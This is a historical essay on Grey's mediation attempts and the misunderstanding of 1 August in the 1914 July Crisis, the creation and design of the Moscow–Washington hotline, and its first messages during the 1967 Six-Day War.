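Grey had probably misread his earlier success in the Balkan crises. Russia had given way or had not pressed the point, and the conference had made this easier but had not caused it. In 1914 Russia was less willing to give way again, and ministers in Vienna had already decided against a diplomatic settlement. Grey could not learn this from Lichnowsky, because officials in Berlin thought their ambassador too fond of peace and kept their plans from him. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, cites Keith Wilson's argument that Grey's confidence in Berlin rested partly on what this misinformed ambassador told him.

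### From four-power mediation to a conference

Wilhelm's one proposal belongs beside Grey's because it overlapped with the plan Grey put forward a day later.

| Date | Terms | Route | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Britain, France, Germany and Italy urge moderation on Vienna and St Petersburg; Austria-Hungary extends its deadline | Grey to the ambassadors in London | No agreement before the deadline passed |
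| 26 July | The French, German and Italian ambassadors confer with Grey; Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia suspend military operations | British embassies in Paris, Berlin and Rome | Germany refused on 27 July |
| 27 July | Austria-Hungary accepts Serbia's answer, or negotiates from it | Lichnowsky to Berlin, then to Vienna | Vienna replied that it was too late |
| 28 July (Wilhelm) | Austria-Hungary holds Belgrade until Serbia keeps its promises | Wilhelm to Jagow, then Bethmann Hollweg to Vienna | Sent on in altered form after the declaration of war |
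| 29 July | Austria-Hungary occupies Belgrade or other places, then states its terms | Lichnowsky to Berlin, then to Vienna | Vienna evaded it, then refused in substance |
| 31 July | Four powers guarantee satisfaction to Austria-Hungary and sovereignty to Serbia | British embassy in Berlin | Germany would not consider it before Russia answered its ultimatum |

Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* describes Britain as the only great power that showed willingness to mediate. Grey made his first attempt after the cabinet had discussed foreign affairs for the first time since the murder. He asked for a longer deadline, probably because he knew how little time there was. Berlin did not forward the request to Vienna until the afternoon of 25 July, about two hours before the ultimatum expired.

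Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, suggested a conference while Grey was out of London for the weekend. Grey approved the idea, and France and Italy accepted. Jagow told the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, that a conference would amount to a court of arbitration and nobody could call one unless Austria-Hungary and Russia asked for it. Grey replied that he wanted only a private, informal discussion, and the ambassadors would propose nothing without first checking that both governments could accept it.

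On those terms the conference could not have imposed anything on Austria-Hungary. Berlin still had some reason to expect an uncomfortable meeting, because Italy was an unreliable ally and might have sided with Britain and France. Christopher Clark calls the plan half-hearted and thinks Grey was indifferent to Austria-Hungary's real position, while Thomas Otte sees no reason to doubt Grey's intentions. Grey never stopped believing in the plan, and in 1915 he wrote that the refusal of a conference had "decided the fate of peace or war for Europe".

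A more serious weakness was that the plan did not cover mobilization. On 25 July Grey told the Russian ambassador that he considered Austrian and Russian mobilization almost inevitable and that mediation could follow it. The next day Lichnowsky warned the Foreign Office that Germany would have to respond if Russia mobilized. Nicolson answered that the main thing was to prevent active military operations. The Russian army could therefore have kept assembling while the ambassadors talked, and Germany would have lost the days on which its war plan depended. Grey acknowledged in his memoirs that this would have put Germany at a disadvantage. He wrote that he would have been willing to arrange guarantees against mobilization during the conference, but he did not offer them at the time. Luigi Albertini, the Italian historian of the crisis, criticized him for treating Russian mobilization as inevitable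 when the British ambassador in St Petersburg was warning Sazonov against it.

Germany refused the conference because Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg wanted to keep the other powers out of Austria-Hungary's dispute with Serbia. They would very probably have refused it even if it had banned mobilization.

### What Berlin passed on

Serbia's conciliatory answer to the ultimatum encouraged Grey. On 27 July he asked Germany, through Lichnowsky, to persuade Vienna to treat the answer as sufficient or as a basis for negotiation. Bethmann Hollweg forwarded the request late that night, explaining to his ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, that Germany had to appear to consider British mediation or the world would hold it responsible for the war. According to *July Crisis*, an online account of the weeks before the war, he also cut the last line of the message, in which Lichnowsky reported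 a general conviction in London that the key to the situation lay in Berlin.

The Austrian ambassador in Berlin, Count Szögyény, sent his own government a franker explanation the same day. He reported that Jagow had told him in strict confidence that Germany would soon forward British proposals, but did not support them and advised Vienna to disregard them. According to Szögyény, Jagow said that Germany had to keep Britain from siding with Russia and France, and that openly refusing to pass on Grey's plans might drive it to do so. Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg both denied this after the war, and Szögyény, an old man close to retirement, may have overstated what he heard. But Bethmann Hollweg's own message to Tschirschky supports Szögyény's account, because it recommended the British proposal mainly for the sake of appearances.

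Vienna needed little encouragement. On 27 July the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, advised Franz Joseph to declare war, partly because Britain, France and Russia might otherwise try again for a peaceful settlement. The army could not invade Serbia in strength until about 12 August, so the declaration on 28 July had little immediate military purpose, but it gave Berchtold an answer to Grey's mediation proposals. The German Foreign Office recorded in its White Book that the Austrians fully appreciated the German effort, but that it had come too late because hostilities had begun.

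### The Halt in Belgrade

Wilhelm had not read Serbia's answer when Bethmann Hollweg sent those instructions. After reading it, he no longer saw a reason for war, and at 10 a.m. on 28 July he wrote to Jagow that he was ready to mediate. He did not trust the Serbs to keep their word, and he thought the Austrian army needed some visible satisfaction after mobilizing for the third time in a few years. He therefore wanted the army to occupy Belgrade, just across the frontier, as a pledge that Serbia would carry out its promises.

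Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed to Tschirschky at 10:15 that night, some ten hours after Austria-Hungary had declared war. He left out Wilhelm's view that there was no longer a reason for war, so an Austrian minister who heard the proposal from Tschirschky would not have known that the Kaiser's enthusiasm for war had gone. Wilhelm had wanted the occupation to guarantee promises that Serbia had already made, but Bethmann Hollweg wrote that Austria-Hungary could use Belgrade to force Serbia to accept all its demands. He also told Tschirschky to carefully avoid giving any impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

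On 29 July Grey put a proposal very similar to Wilhelm's to Lichnowsky. The idea of taking Belgrade as a pledge had wide support, and Rauchensteiner writes that it became a key part of British policy. In Grey's version Austria-Hungary would occupy the city or other places, announce its terms, and leave room for the other powers to mediate with Russia, whereas Wilhelm wanted to mediate himself. Wilhelm's brother, Prince Henry, had telegraphed George V to ask him to keep France and Russia neutral, and George recommended the British version directly to him in his reply of 30 July. According to the summary in *On This Day*, a chronicle of the war, George wrote that he was trying to persuade France and Russia to stop their preparations if Austria-Hungary would go no further than Belgrade, and that he hoped the Kaiser would influence Vienna.

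Rauchensteiner asks who would have guaranteed that Europe would stand by while Austrian troops held the Serbian capital. Seizing Belgrade and stopping there would also have required a different operation, because the Austrian plan sent its main attack into Serbia from Bosnia in the west. Russia, too, had to believe that the Austrians would stop and later leave. Sazonov agreed on 31 July to a formula under which Russia would wait if Austria-Hungary halted its troops and let the great powers consider Serbia's case, but by then the whole Russian army was mobilizing.

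By the morning of 31 July Grey understood the problem. He wrote in a telegram to Goschen, printed in *A Popular History of The Great War*, that the obstacle had been "Austrian mistrust of Servian assurances, and Russian mistrust of Austrian intentions". Fearon would later call this a commitment problem, and Grey's remedy was an outside guarantee. The four powers would promise Austria-Hungary full satisfaction and promise Russia that Serbia would keep its sovereignty and territory, while all sides would suspend military preparations as well as operations. His conference plan five days earlier had lacked this last condition.

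Grey also told Lichnowsky that morning that he would back any reasonable German proposal in St Petersburg and Paris. *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes his promise that if Russia and France rejected it, Britain "would have nothing more to do with the consequences". It also quotes his warning that Britain would be drawn in if no such proposal came and France became involved. The offer gave Berlin a better chance of separating Britain from its friends than any Grey had made before. When Goschen urged Jagow to take up the plan that evening, Germany had already sent its ultimatum to Russia, and Jagow answered that he could consider nothing until Russia replied.

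### The night of 29 to 30 July

Grey had first given a plain warning on the afternoon of 29 July, after explaining his version of the Halt in Belgrade. He told Lichnowsky, in a private and friendly way, that Britain could stand aside as long as the conflict remained between Austria-Hungary and Russia. He added that if Germany and France became involved, the British government might have to decide quickly and could not stand aside for long. Lichnowsky's report reached Berlin shortly after 9 p.m.

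Bethmann Hollweg had apparently not read it when he received Goschen later that evening and made an offer of his own. If Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe, though he would not promise the same for the French colonies. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, found "something very crude and almost childlike" in German diplomacy when he heard of the offer, and Grey refused it the next day.

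After reading Lichnowsky's telegram, Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna two messages that were quite unlike his earlier ones. At 2:55 a.m. on 30 July he forwarded Grey's proposal and warning in full and emphatically urged Vienna to accept mediation. He pointed out that Italy and Romania would probably not join their allies, which would leave Germany and Austria-Hungary to face four great powers alone. Germany, he added, would take the main blow. Five minutes later, in a telegram about Austria-Hungary's failure to talk to Russia, he wrote that Germany would do its duty as an ally but refused to let Vienna drag it into a world war without listening to German advice.

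Berchtold gave no clear answer that day. Bethmann Hollweg sent a stronger instruction in the evening but suspended it before midnight. The German generals were meanwhile giving Vienna the opposite advice, as 1914-1918-online notes. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged his Austrian counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, to mobilize against Russia at once. By Conrad's account, Berchtold asked who ruled in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann. On 31 July Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to answer Grey politely without accepting the substance of his plan. They insisted that the war on Serbia continue and that Russia stop mobilizing before any mediation could begin.

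It is hard to say whether Bethmann Hollweg would have succeeded had he written in this way on 27 July. Austria-Hungary could not safely fight Russia without Germany, so a real threat to withdraw German support should have carried great weight. Even in the night telegrams, he made no such threat. He complained about Austria-Hungary and pressed it hard, but repeated that Germany would honour the alliance.

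### The dispute over Grey's warning

Grey's reputation has suffered from the suspicion that he could have stopped Berlin by speaking earlier. Otte (2015), in *The Long Shadow of War*, complains that Grey's critics dominate the field and that the wider public sees him as an incompetent amateur who plunged Britain into war. David Lloyd George, Grey's cabinet colleague in 1914, did much to create this picture. He wrote in his memoirs that if Britain had said in time at what point it would fight, the Germans would have had a chance to change their plans. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, had made the same argument on 25 July, writing that Germany might hesitate if it expected to find Britain beside France and Russia, but he had changed his mind by the 31st.

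Grey's defenders argue first that the cabinet constrained him. At its meeting on 29 July only Grey and Winston Churchill favoured intervention, and the ministers, in the words of one of them, "decided not to decide". They had Grey tell Lichnowsky not to count on British neutrality, and tell the French and Russians not to count on British help. In his memoirs, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Edward Grey*, Grey wrote that he was convinced Britain must support France, but thought it quite possible that the cabinet would not agree, in which case he would have to resign. The introduction to Gooch and Temperley's volume of British documents confirms that he largely shared Crowe's views but could not act on them or even explain himself. Grey himself also wanted to stay vague, because he feared that a firm promise of support would make France and Russia more willing to risk war.

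Germany had also received many warnings. In 1912 Grey told Berlin that Britain might not stand by if Germany tried to crush France, and on 9 July 1914 he told Lichnowsky that Britain would not side with an aggressor. Lichnowsky had warned Berlin so often that in February Jagow had asked him to be "a little more optimistic" about the English. On 27 July Grey sent something closer to what Fearon calls a costly signal by pointing to an order that kept the British fleet together after its manoeuvres. He did this to counter a belief in Germany and Austria-Hungary that Britain would stand aside, as Helfferich recounts with some indignation. But Grey told the Russian ambassador that the order did not commit Britain to anything beyond diplomatic action, which weakened the signal.

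The British royal family made Britain's position less clear. George V met Prince Henry on 26 July and, by Henry's account, told him that Britain would try to keep out of the war and would remain neutral. According to the king's own note of the conversation, he hoped for neutrality but feared that Britain would be dragged in. Wilhelm preferred Henry's version, and is supposed to have told his navy minister, Admiral Tirpitz, that he had the word of a king. He trusted this informal remark more than the repeated warnings of a trained ambassador.

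Mombauer thinks the whole debate exaggerates British influence. She argues that German leaders would have liked Britain to be neutral but had accepted the risk that it would join the war, and that Grey's attitude did not make "the slightest difference" to their resolve. Her argument is persuasive for the generals. Wilhelm had boasted in 1911 that Britain could land only 50,000 men on a continent where armies numbered millions. In March 1914, however, Bethmann Hollweg expected Britain to stay neutral at first and to intervene if France was being defeated, so he may have been gambling on a delay more than on lasting neutrality.

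Her conclusion is too strong in Bethmann Hollweg's case, because his telegrams to Vienna changed within hours of the warning on 29 July. In her own article for 1914-1918-online she writes that he tried to restrain Austria-Hungary only when it was clear that Britain would fight. The divided cabinet explains why Grey could not promise to go to war, but it does not fully excuse him, because the warning that alarmed Bethmann Hollweg was a private remark made while the cabinet was still undecided. Grey could probably have said as much on 25 or 26 July, before Austria-Hungary declared war. That might have brought German pressure on Vienna a few days sooner, but it is much less certain that the pressure would have been enough, given what Berchtold and the generals wanted.

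### 1 August, hour by hour

On the morning of 1 August, with the German ultimatum to Russia about to expire, Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, called on Lichnowsky and said that Grey hoped to tell him something that afternoon which might prevent the catastrophe. Lichnowsky gathered from a remark of Tyrrell's that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and keep France out of the war. Grey had not asked the French whether they would desert their Russian ally, but he then telephoned Lichnowsky and asked whether Germany would promise not to attack France if France stayed neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky said yes on his own responsibility and reported all this in a telegram. The Gazette's *World War 1* gives its time as 11:14 a.m.

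Soon after 2 p.m. Lichnowsky sent a still more hopeful telegram. Tyrrell had come back and told him that Grey wanted to propose British neutrality even if Germany fought both France and Russia.

The first telegram reached Berlin, which was an hour ahead of London, at 4:23 p.m., about four hours after Lichnowsky sent it. France had ordered mobilization at 3:40, according to *On This Day*, and Wilhelm signed the German order at 5 p.m. Jagow brought him the deciphered telegram a few minutes later, and Wilhelm had to call back Moltke, who had just left with the order. Wilhelm was delighted. Tirpitz remarked that "the risk-theory is working", referring to the theory on which he had built the German fleet, that it would make Britain afraid to fight.

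Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. By Moltke's later account, he replied that nobody could improvise the movement of an army of millions, and that it would arrive in the east as a disorderly crowd without supplies. The general staff had given up its separate plan for an eastern campaign the year before. Wilhelm said that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer. They eventually agreed that the army would assemble in the west as planned but not attack France, and that some of it could go east afterwards.

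The German plan also required the 16th Division to occupy the railways of neutral Luxembourg that night. Bethmann Hollweg insisted that the division stay out while a British offer was open. Without consulting Moltke, who was close to despair, Wilhelm had an aide order it to stop. A small detachment had already crossed the frontier and seized a railway station, but a second party drove after it and called it back.

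At about 7 p.m. Wilhelm telegraphed George V that the offer had come too late to stop his mobilization on both fronts, but that he would not attack France if it offered him neutrality and Britain guaranteed this with its fleet and army. Bethmann Hollweg told Lichnowsky to promise that German troops would not cross the French frontier before 7 p.m. on Monday, 3 August. Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg were now asking Britain to guarantee French neutrality by force, which went far beyond Grey's question on the telephone. That evening in St Petersburg, the German ambassador handed over the declaration of war on Russia.

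Grey had by then drawn back. He received Lichnowsky at 3:30 p.m. London time, half an hour before Wilhelm signed the mobilization order in Berlin. Grey's record of the talk, printed in *A Popular History of The Great War*, calls the German reply on Belgian neutrality "a matter of very great regret" because the subject affected British feeling. He refused to promise that Britain would stay neutral even if Germany respected Belgium, but he raised the possibility that the French and German armies might face each other without either attacking. Wilson (1994), in *Understanding the ‘misunderstanding’ of 1 August 1914*, reports that as Lichnowsky left, he told a newspaper editor he met in St James's Park, "I am afraid we can do no more."

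George V received Wilhelm's telegram that evening and sent for Grey, who drafted the reply. The king wrote that there must be "some misunderstanding" of a suggestion made in friendly conversation. Grey and Lichnowsky had been discussing how to avoid fighting between the French and German armies while Austria-Hungary and Russia might still reach agreement. The Gazette summarizes the reply as saying that Britain would have stayed neutral only if Germany attacked neither France nor Russia, which is clearer than anything in the king's text. Wilhelm still understood from the reply, which reached him at about 11 p.m., shortly after his last message to Nicholas had gone out, that there was no offer. He sent for Moltke, showed him the telegram, and told him he could now do as he liked. German troops entered Luxembourg the next day.

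The exchange between the two monarchs took about four hours and corrected a mistake that had briefly halted part of the German advance. Wilhelm had no reason to doubt the correction, since George was denying an offer that Germany badly wanted, and a false denial would have gained Britain nothing. The telegram could not help with anything else, because France would not abandon Russia, Germany had no plan for fighting Russia alone, and Britain would not promise to stand aside while Germany defeated France.

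Albertini did not accept that Lichnowsky had simply misheard. He called Grey's conduct that day an inexplicable blunder and thought Grey had failed to speak frankly to the ambassador. The British documents partly support him. On the same day, Grey wrote to Sir Francis Bertie, his ambassador in Paris, that the French and German armies might both mobilize but stay on their own sides of the frontier. Bertie replied that he could not imagine France keeping quiet while Germany attacked its ally. So Grey had been considering some arrangement that would keep the west at peace. Lichnowsky, desperate to prevent a war between Britain and Germany, mistook a half-formed idea for an offer.

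## The building of the Moscow–Washington hotline, 1958 to 1963

Like the leaders of 1914, American and Soviet officials feared that another government might choose to start a war. By the late 1950s they also feared that a faulty radar, a stray missile or a wrong guess about why the other side's bombers had taken off could set off a war that neither government had chosen. Experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss safeguards against surprise attack but reached no firm conclusions. The idea of a direct link came from outside these talks.

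### A strategist and a magazine editor

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, credit two Americans with first suggesting the hotline to officials in Washington, in 1958. They were Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine.

On 20 March 1960 Gorkin published an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) quotes the letter, which asked the two leaders to consider a telephone line between them, open 24 hours a day, with interpreters standing by. Thousands of readers joined a letter-writing campaign, and Gorkin won the support of Khrushchev and of both candidates in that year's presidential election, John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon.

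In 1961 Schelling led a panel on war by miscalculation for John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the panel recommended the telephone line. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that Kennedy raise it with Khrushchev at their summit in Vienna that June. According to State Department records, Kennedy did not, apparently because other business took priority. On 21 June, with a crisis over Berlin approaching, George McGhee, a senior official, urged the department to propose the idea to Khrushchev directly. McGhee thought the offer itself would be useful because it would show Moscow that Washington saw a grave risk of nuclear war if the Soviets forced the issue.

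The CIA's analysts had more doubts. In a draft of *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link Between the Kremlin and the White House* (1961), they pointed out that a leader who feared a surprise attack would expect the attacker to offer general assurances of peace, so reassurances by telephone would probably be "heavily discounted." Fearon later made much the same argument about cheap talk.

The analysts thought that two kinds of message could work even between leaders who distrusted each other. If one side lost control of a missile or bomber, it could warn the other, which would probably believe the warning because an attacker was unlikely to begin with a single weapon and announce it. A president alarmed by signs of a Soviet attack could also tell Khrushchev that he suspected one and was putting his own bombers in the air as a precaution. Khrushchev would probably see the American alert as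 defensive if he had planned no attack, and might call off the attack if he had planned one.

They also worried about misuse. Governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and a telephone would let one leader demand answers that the other did not want to give. In a version catalogued a day later, the CIA repeated a warning that Khrushchev might call whenever an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union, to press the United States to stop the flights.

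Others in Washington opposed the link outright. According to Thacher, State Department officials disliked the idea of a president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group, organized letters against it.

The two governments began to discuss a link formally in 1962, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, but each made it part of a much larger plan. The United States included it in an outline treaty in April. The Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft in July and would not separate it from the rest of its programme for general disarmament. Kennedy did not seem to be in a hurry either. When a reporter asked him on 23 July about a telephone line to Khrushchev, he answered that communications were not the problem at present: "We understand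 each other, but we differ" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962).

### The slow messages of October 1962

Kennedy's answer was reasonable for Berlin, where the two governments knew and disliked each other's positions. It did not suit the Cuban missile crisis three months later, when both leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war and feared that events would move faster than they could respond.

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter suggesting a way out. The American embassy's telegram, reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), shows fairly exactly how long the letter took to reach the White House. A messenger brought it to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. in Moscow (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy dated its telegram with the translation 7 p.m. (noon in Washington), and the text went to the White House at 9:15 that evening. The whole process took eleven and a half hours,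 including more than nine after the time marked on the telegram. *Time* magazine later reported that some exchanges in the crisis took as long as seven hours, but this one took longer. In 1914 Lichnowsky's telegram about British neutrality took about four hours to get from London to Berlin.

A second letter from Khrushchev, with harder terms, arrived before Kennedy had answered the first. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy and his advisers had to guess at Moscow's intentions from two contradictory letters.

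Both leaders then turned to the news media. Kennedy's answer went to the US embassy in Moscow at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October. According to a note at the head of the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), officials had already given the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press, presumably so that it would reach Moscow by the fastest route. The next day Khrushchev announced on public radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. Kennedy replied to the broadcast without waiting for the official text. The White House released his reply at 4:35 p.m., and the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) followed at 5:03.

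Radio was fast, but everybody could listen. Neither leader could explore terms on the air, and their allies heard of concessions at the same moment as their enemies. But the publicity gave Kennedy more reason to believe Khrushchev's promise to withdraw than a private message would have, because Khrushchev could hardly go back on it after announcing it to the whole world.

### The agreement and its critics

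On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Geneva conference a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It presented the link as a measure the two governments could agree on separately. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. Negotiators met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June, when they signed a memorandum of understanding that set up the link. Miller describes the memorandum as the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The line opened on 30 August.

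The CIA's analysts had expected trouble from allies, above all from Konrad Adenauer in West Germany and Charles de Gaulle in France, who might suspect Washington and Moscow of deciding NATO matters between themselves. Britain tried to join the arrangement as a third partner, according to Clingendael's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006). In their 1964 platform, the Republicans accused the government of alienating allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend".

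This was a weak objection to the link itself, because the United States could already talk easily to its allies and was unlikely to fight an accidental nuclear war with them. The allies still had some grounds for complaint. Simon and Simon point out that when two superpowers can settle matters within hours, their allies may get no say in decisions about their own fate. France arranged its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967.

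### How the link worked

In 1963 the hotline was a pair of teletype terminals. An operator typed a message at one end, and a printer typed it out at the other. The link has never been a telephone, although films and cartoons show a red one on the president's desk. The main circuit was a leased telegraph line that ran about 4,800 miles from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and served as a backup if the cable failed. Both circuits were open at all hours and could carry traffic in both directions at once. Operators tested the link every hour, with the two sides taking turns to send.

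Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet and a year's spare parts. The receiving side translated each message. This let a leader choose his words exactly and rely on his own translators for the messages he received, but he never saw the translation of what he sent and could not correct it.

The Soviet Union bought four ETCRRM cipher machines from the United States to encrypt messages at its terminal, according to Crypto Museum. The machine combined each character of a message with a random character from a tape, and a machine with a matching tape at the other end reversed the process. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send and gave the matching copies to the other's embassy in its capital, which sent them home. Thacher explains that neither side would consider using its latest cipher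 equipment for the link, for fear of showing the other how much it knew.

The memorandum made each government responsible for the line on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. According to a press report of 26 August 1963, retold in Real Time 1960s' *Moscow Washington hot line up and running*, the Soviet terminal was in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office, with arrangements to send him copies of messages wherever he was. In 1961 the CIA had worried that Khrushchev's communications might not be as good as Kennedy's when Khrushchev was away from Moscow.

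The teletype sent 66 words a minute, so a 200-word message took about three minutes and a 2,500-word message would have taken less than forty. Most of the remaining delay would come from people drafting, translating and deciding.

The cable was the weak point because it ran for thousands of miles through other countries. Thacher collects newspaper reports that a Danish bulldozer driver cut it in April 1965, a manhole fire in Maryland knocked out a circuit the next month, and a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. A thief reportedly stole twenty feet of it without knowing what it was.

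A 1971 agreement added satellite links, which came into service in 1978, and a 1984 agreement added fax machines, which had replaced the teletypes by 1988. Since 2008 the two governments have exchanged messages by email over a dedicated computer network.

### Text instead of voice

Both Gorkin and Schelling's panel had proposed a telephone. By April 1963 the American government preferred text, and *Time* reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Simon and Simon describe a wider concern that a live call could produce hasty decisions, outbursts, awkward phrasing and mistranslations. An interpreter would have had to translate threats and conditions on the spot, and neither leader could have taken back what the other had heard. With text, each leader could review messages with his advisers before sending or answering them, and had an exact record of what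 the other had written. Thacher adds that nobody wanted the two leaders to fall into idle chat.

The misunderstanding of 1 August 1914 is a good argument for text, since it began with spoken remarks and a telephone call and ended with a short telegram. But two days earlier, a telephone would have helped by letting Wilhelm ask Nicholas which measures had been "decided five days ago".

With text, therefore, the leaders could not quickly ask each other to clarify an ambiguous phrase or hear each other's tone of voice. It was also harder to know whose views a message expressed, since a committee can write a text and put one man's name to it. Simon and Simon consider written exchanges between heads of government a cumbersome way to negotiate, and they argue that ambassadors still have to do that work through another channel.

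Text would also have been slow in the emergency that had inspired the link, an accidental missile launch. Leaders might have had only minutes to explain what had happened and be believed. Thacher thinks the teletype could have carried little more than a message prepared in advance. A telephone would have been quicker, but it would have brought all the risks of a conversation through interpreters between two frightened men.

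### What the designers wanted it for

The overall purpose was to lower the risk that an emergency would turn into nuclear war. Simon and Simon draw on the memorandum and earlier studies to set out what leaders were meant to be able to do with the link:

- share information
- signal that a matter was urgent
- tell the other side their intentions
- propose joint action
- negotiate
- clear up misunderstandings
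- explain an unforeseen and possibly fatal event before it led to war

They add that the link was confidential, so leaders could discuss their differences without playing to the public, and that it let them bypass their own bureaucracies.

Some of these uses depend much less on trust than others. An explanation of a stray missile can work between enemies, because both want to avoid a war over an accident and the recipient can check part of the story on his own radar. A statement of intentions still gives the recipient little reason to believe it, however fast it travels. Negotiation takes several rounds of offers and answers, and the teletype was poorly suited to that.

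The list is also broader than what the two governments wrote down. In the working paper of December 1962, the Americans said it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation for using the link. They gave one example, a military crisis that seemed to threaten either country directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. They wanted to keep the link for emergencies so that other business would not reduce its value. The memorandum says only that the link is for use "in time of emergency" and leaves each leader to decide what counts as one.

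Schelling wanted the link for wartime too. Miller quotes him arguing that two nuclear powers fighting a war neither had wanted would need some way to agree on limits and then to stop. But Desmond Ball, a specialist on nuclear command systems, concluded in 1991 that the hotline would not survive a large nuclear exchange.

The agreement also placed no limits on what a leader could write. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit", and a leader could use it to threaten or deceive as easily as to reassure.

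## The hotline from 5 to 8 June 1967: first messages, the cease-fire and the USS Liberty

Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline between 12 May and 4 June 1967, when it might still have helped to prevent the war. The crisis began on 12 May, when Moscow gave Egypt the false report about Israeli forces near Syria. Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters about the crisis through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May. Kosygin also wrote to the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 26 May. In his note, which is in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Six-Day War*, he appealed to Israel to do everything it could to avoid a military conflict.

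Simon and Simon treat the silence on the hotline as evidence against Moscow. Soviet diplomats answered American approaches with general assurances of peace, and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, questioned whether the Security Council needed to meet. Kosygin's letter to Johnson warned that Soviet restraint would end if the Arab states' interests suffered. On 28 May Johnson asked Kosygin for parallel action, and Rusk, the secretary of state, asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, for joint action. Neither got an answer. The only direct contacts Simon and Simon list for the following week are two meetings between the ambassadors in New York.

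But Johnson did not use the line either, even to repeat an appeal that Kosygin had ignored. The Americans had meant it only for emergencies, and until 5 June they thought they had time. Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington that week, and Israel had promised not to start fighting while diplomacy continued. Johnson told the British prime minister afterwards that he had counted on "at least a clean week for diplomacy". Israel decided to strike without telling him, so he could not have warned Kosygin. An earlier hotline message might have helped if the Soviets had been willing to press Egypt to reopen the Straits of Tiran, but there is little sign that they were.

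### Twenty messages in six days

From 5 to 10 June the two leaders exchanged 19 messages, and the Americans used the line one other time, to retransmit a telegram from Rusk. Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges. No message was longer than 500 words. Those from Moscow averaged 99 words in Russian and those from Washington 167 in English. Simon and Simon relate the difference partly to Johnson's talkative manner and Kosygin's dour one, although Russian has no articles and usually needs fewer words.

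As in 1914, several people worked on messages that one man signed. Little evidence survives of how the Soviet messages were written, but the Politburo, the highest Soviet decision-making body, was in session throughout the war, and Simon and Simon assume that it discussed most or all of them. The government records in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give more detail on the American side. Rusk did much of the drafting, especially at first, and a handful of senior advisers revised the texts, usually in the White House Situation Room. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom Johnson called back for the crisis, remembered these meetings as "pretty frenetic" but without real disputes, and said that Johnson watched the drafts with great care.

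The table gives the messages of the first four days in Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead.

| Date | Sender | Sent | Received | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Kosygin | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | The great powers should end the fighting |
| 5 June | White House | 8:15 a.m. | 8:33 a.m. | Rusk's earlier telegram to Gromyko |
| 5 June | Johnson | 8:57 a.m. | 8:59 a.m. | American support for action at the United Nations |
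| 6 June | Kosygin | 5:34 a.m. | 5:43 a.m. | Cease-fire and withdrawal |
| 6 June | Johnson | 10:21 a.m. | 10:43 a.m. | American draft resolution; the aircraft carriers |
| 6 June | Kosygin | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | New instructions to Fedorenko |
| 6 June | Johnson | 8:23 p.m. | 8:28 p.m. | The cease-fire resolution |
| 7 June | Kosygin | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | Israel's failure to cease fire |
| 7 June | Johnson | 11:18 a.m. | 11:25 a.m. | Security Council meeting; false charges against the United States |
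| 8 June | Kosygin | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | Israeli withdrawal |
| 8 June | Johnson | 11:17 a.m. | 11:24 a.m. | The USS *Liberty* |
| 8 June | Johnson | 12:01 p.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Reply on the cease-fire |
| 8 June | Kosygin | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | News of the *Liberty* passed to Cairo |
| 8 June | Johnson | 3:58 p.m. | 4:00 p.m. | Thanks |

### The first exchange

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, telephoned Johnson at 7:57 a.m. on 5 June, almost six hours after the war began. He said that the hotline was operating and that Kosygin was "allegedly" at the other end, asking whether the president was in the room with the machine. Johnson asked what the Soviets would want next, and McNamara said he didn't know.

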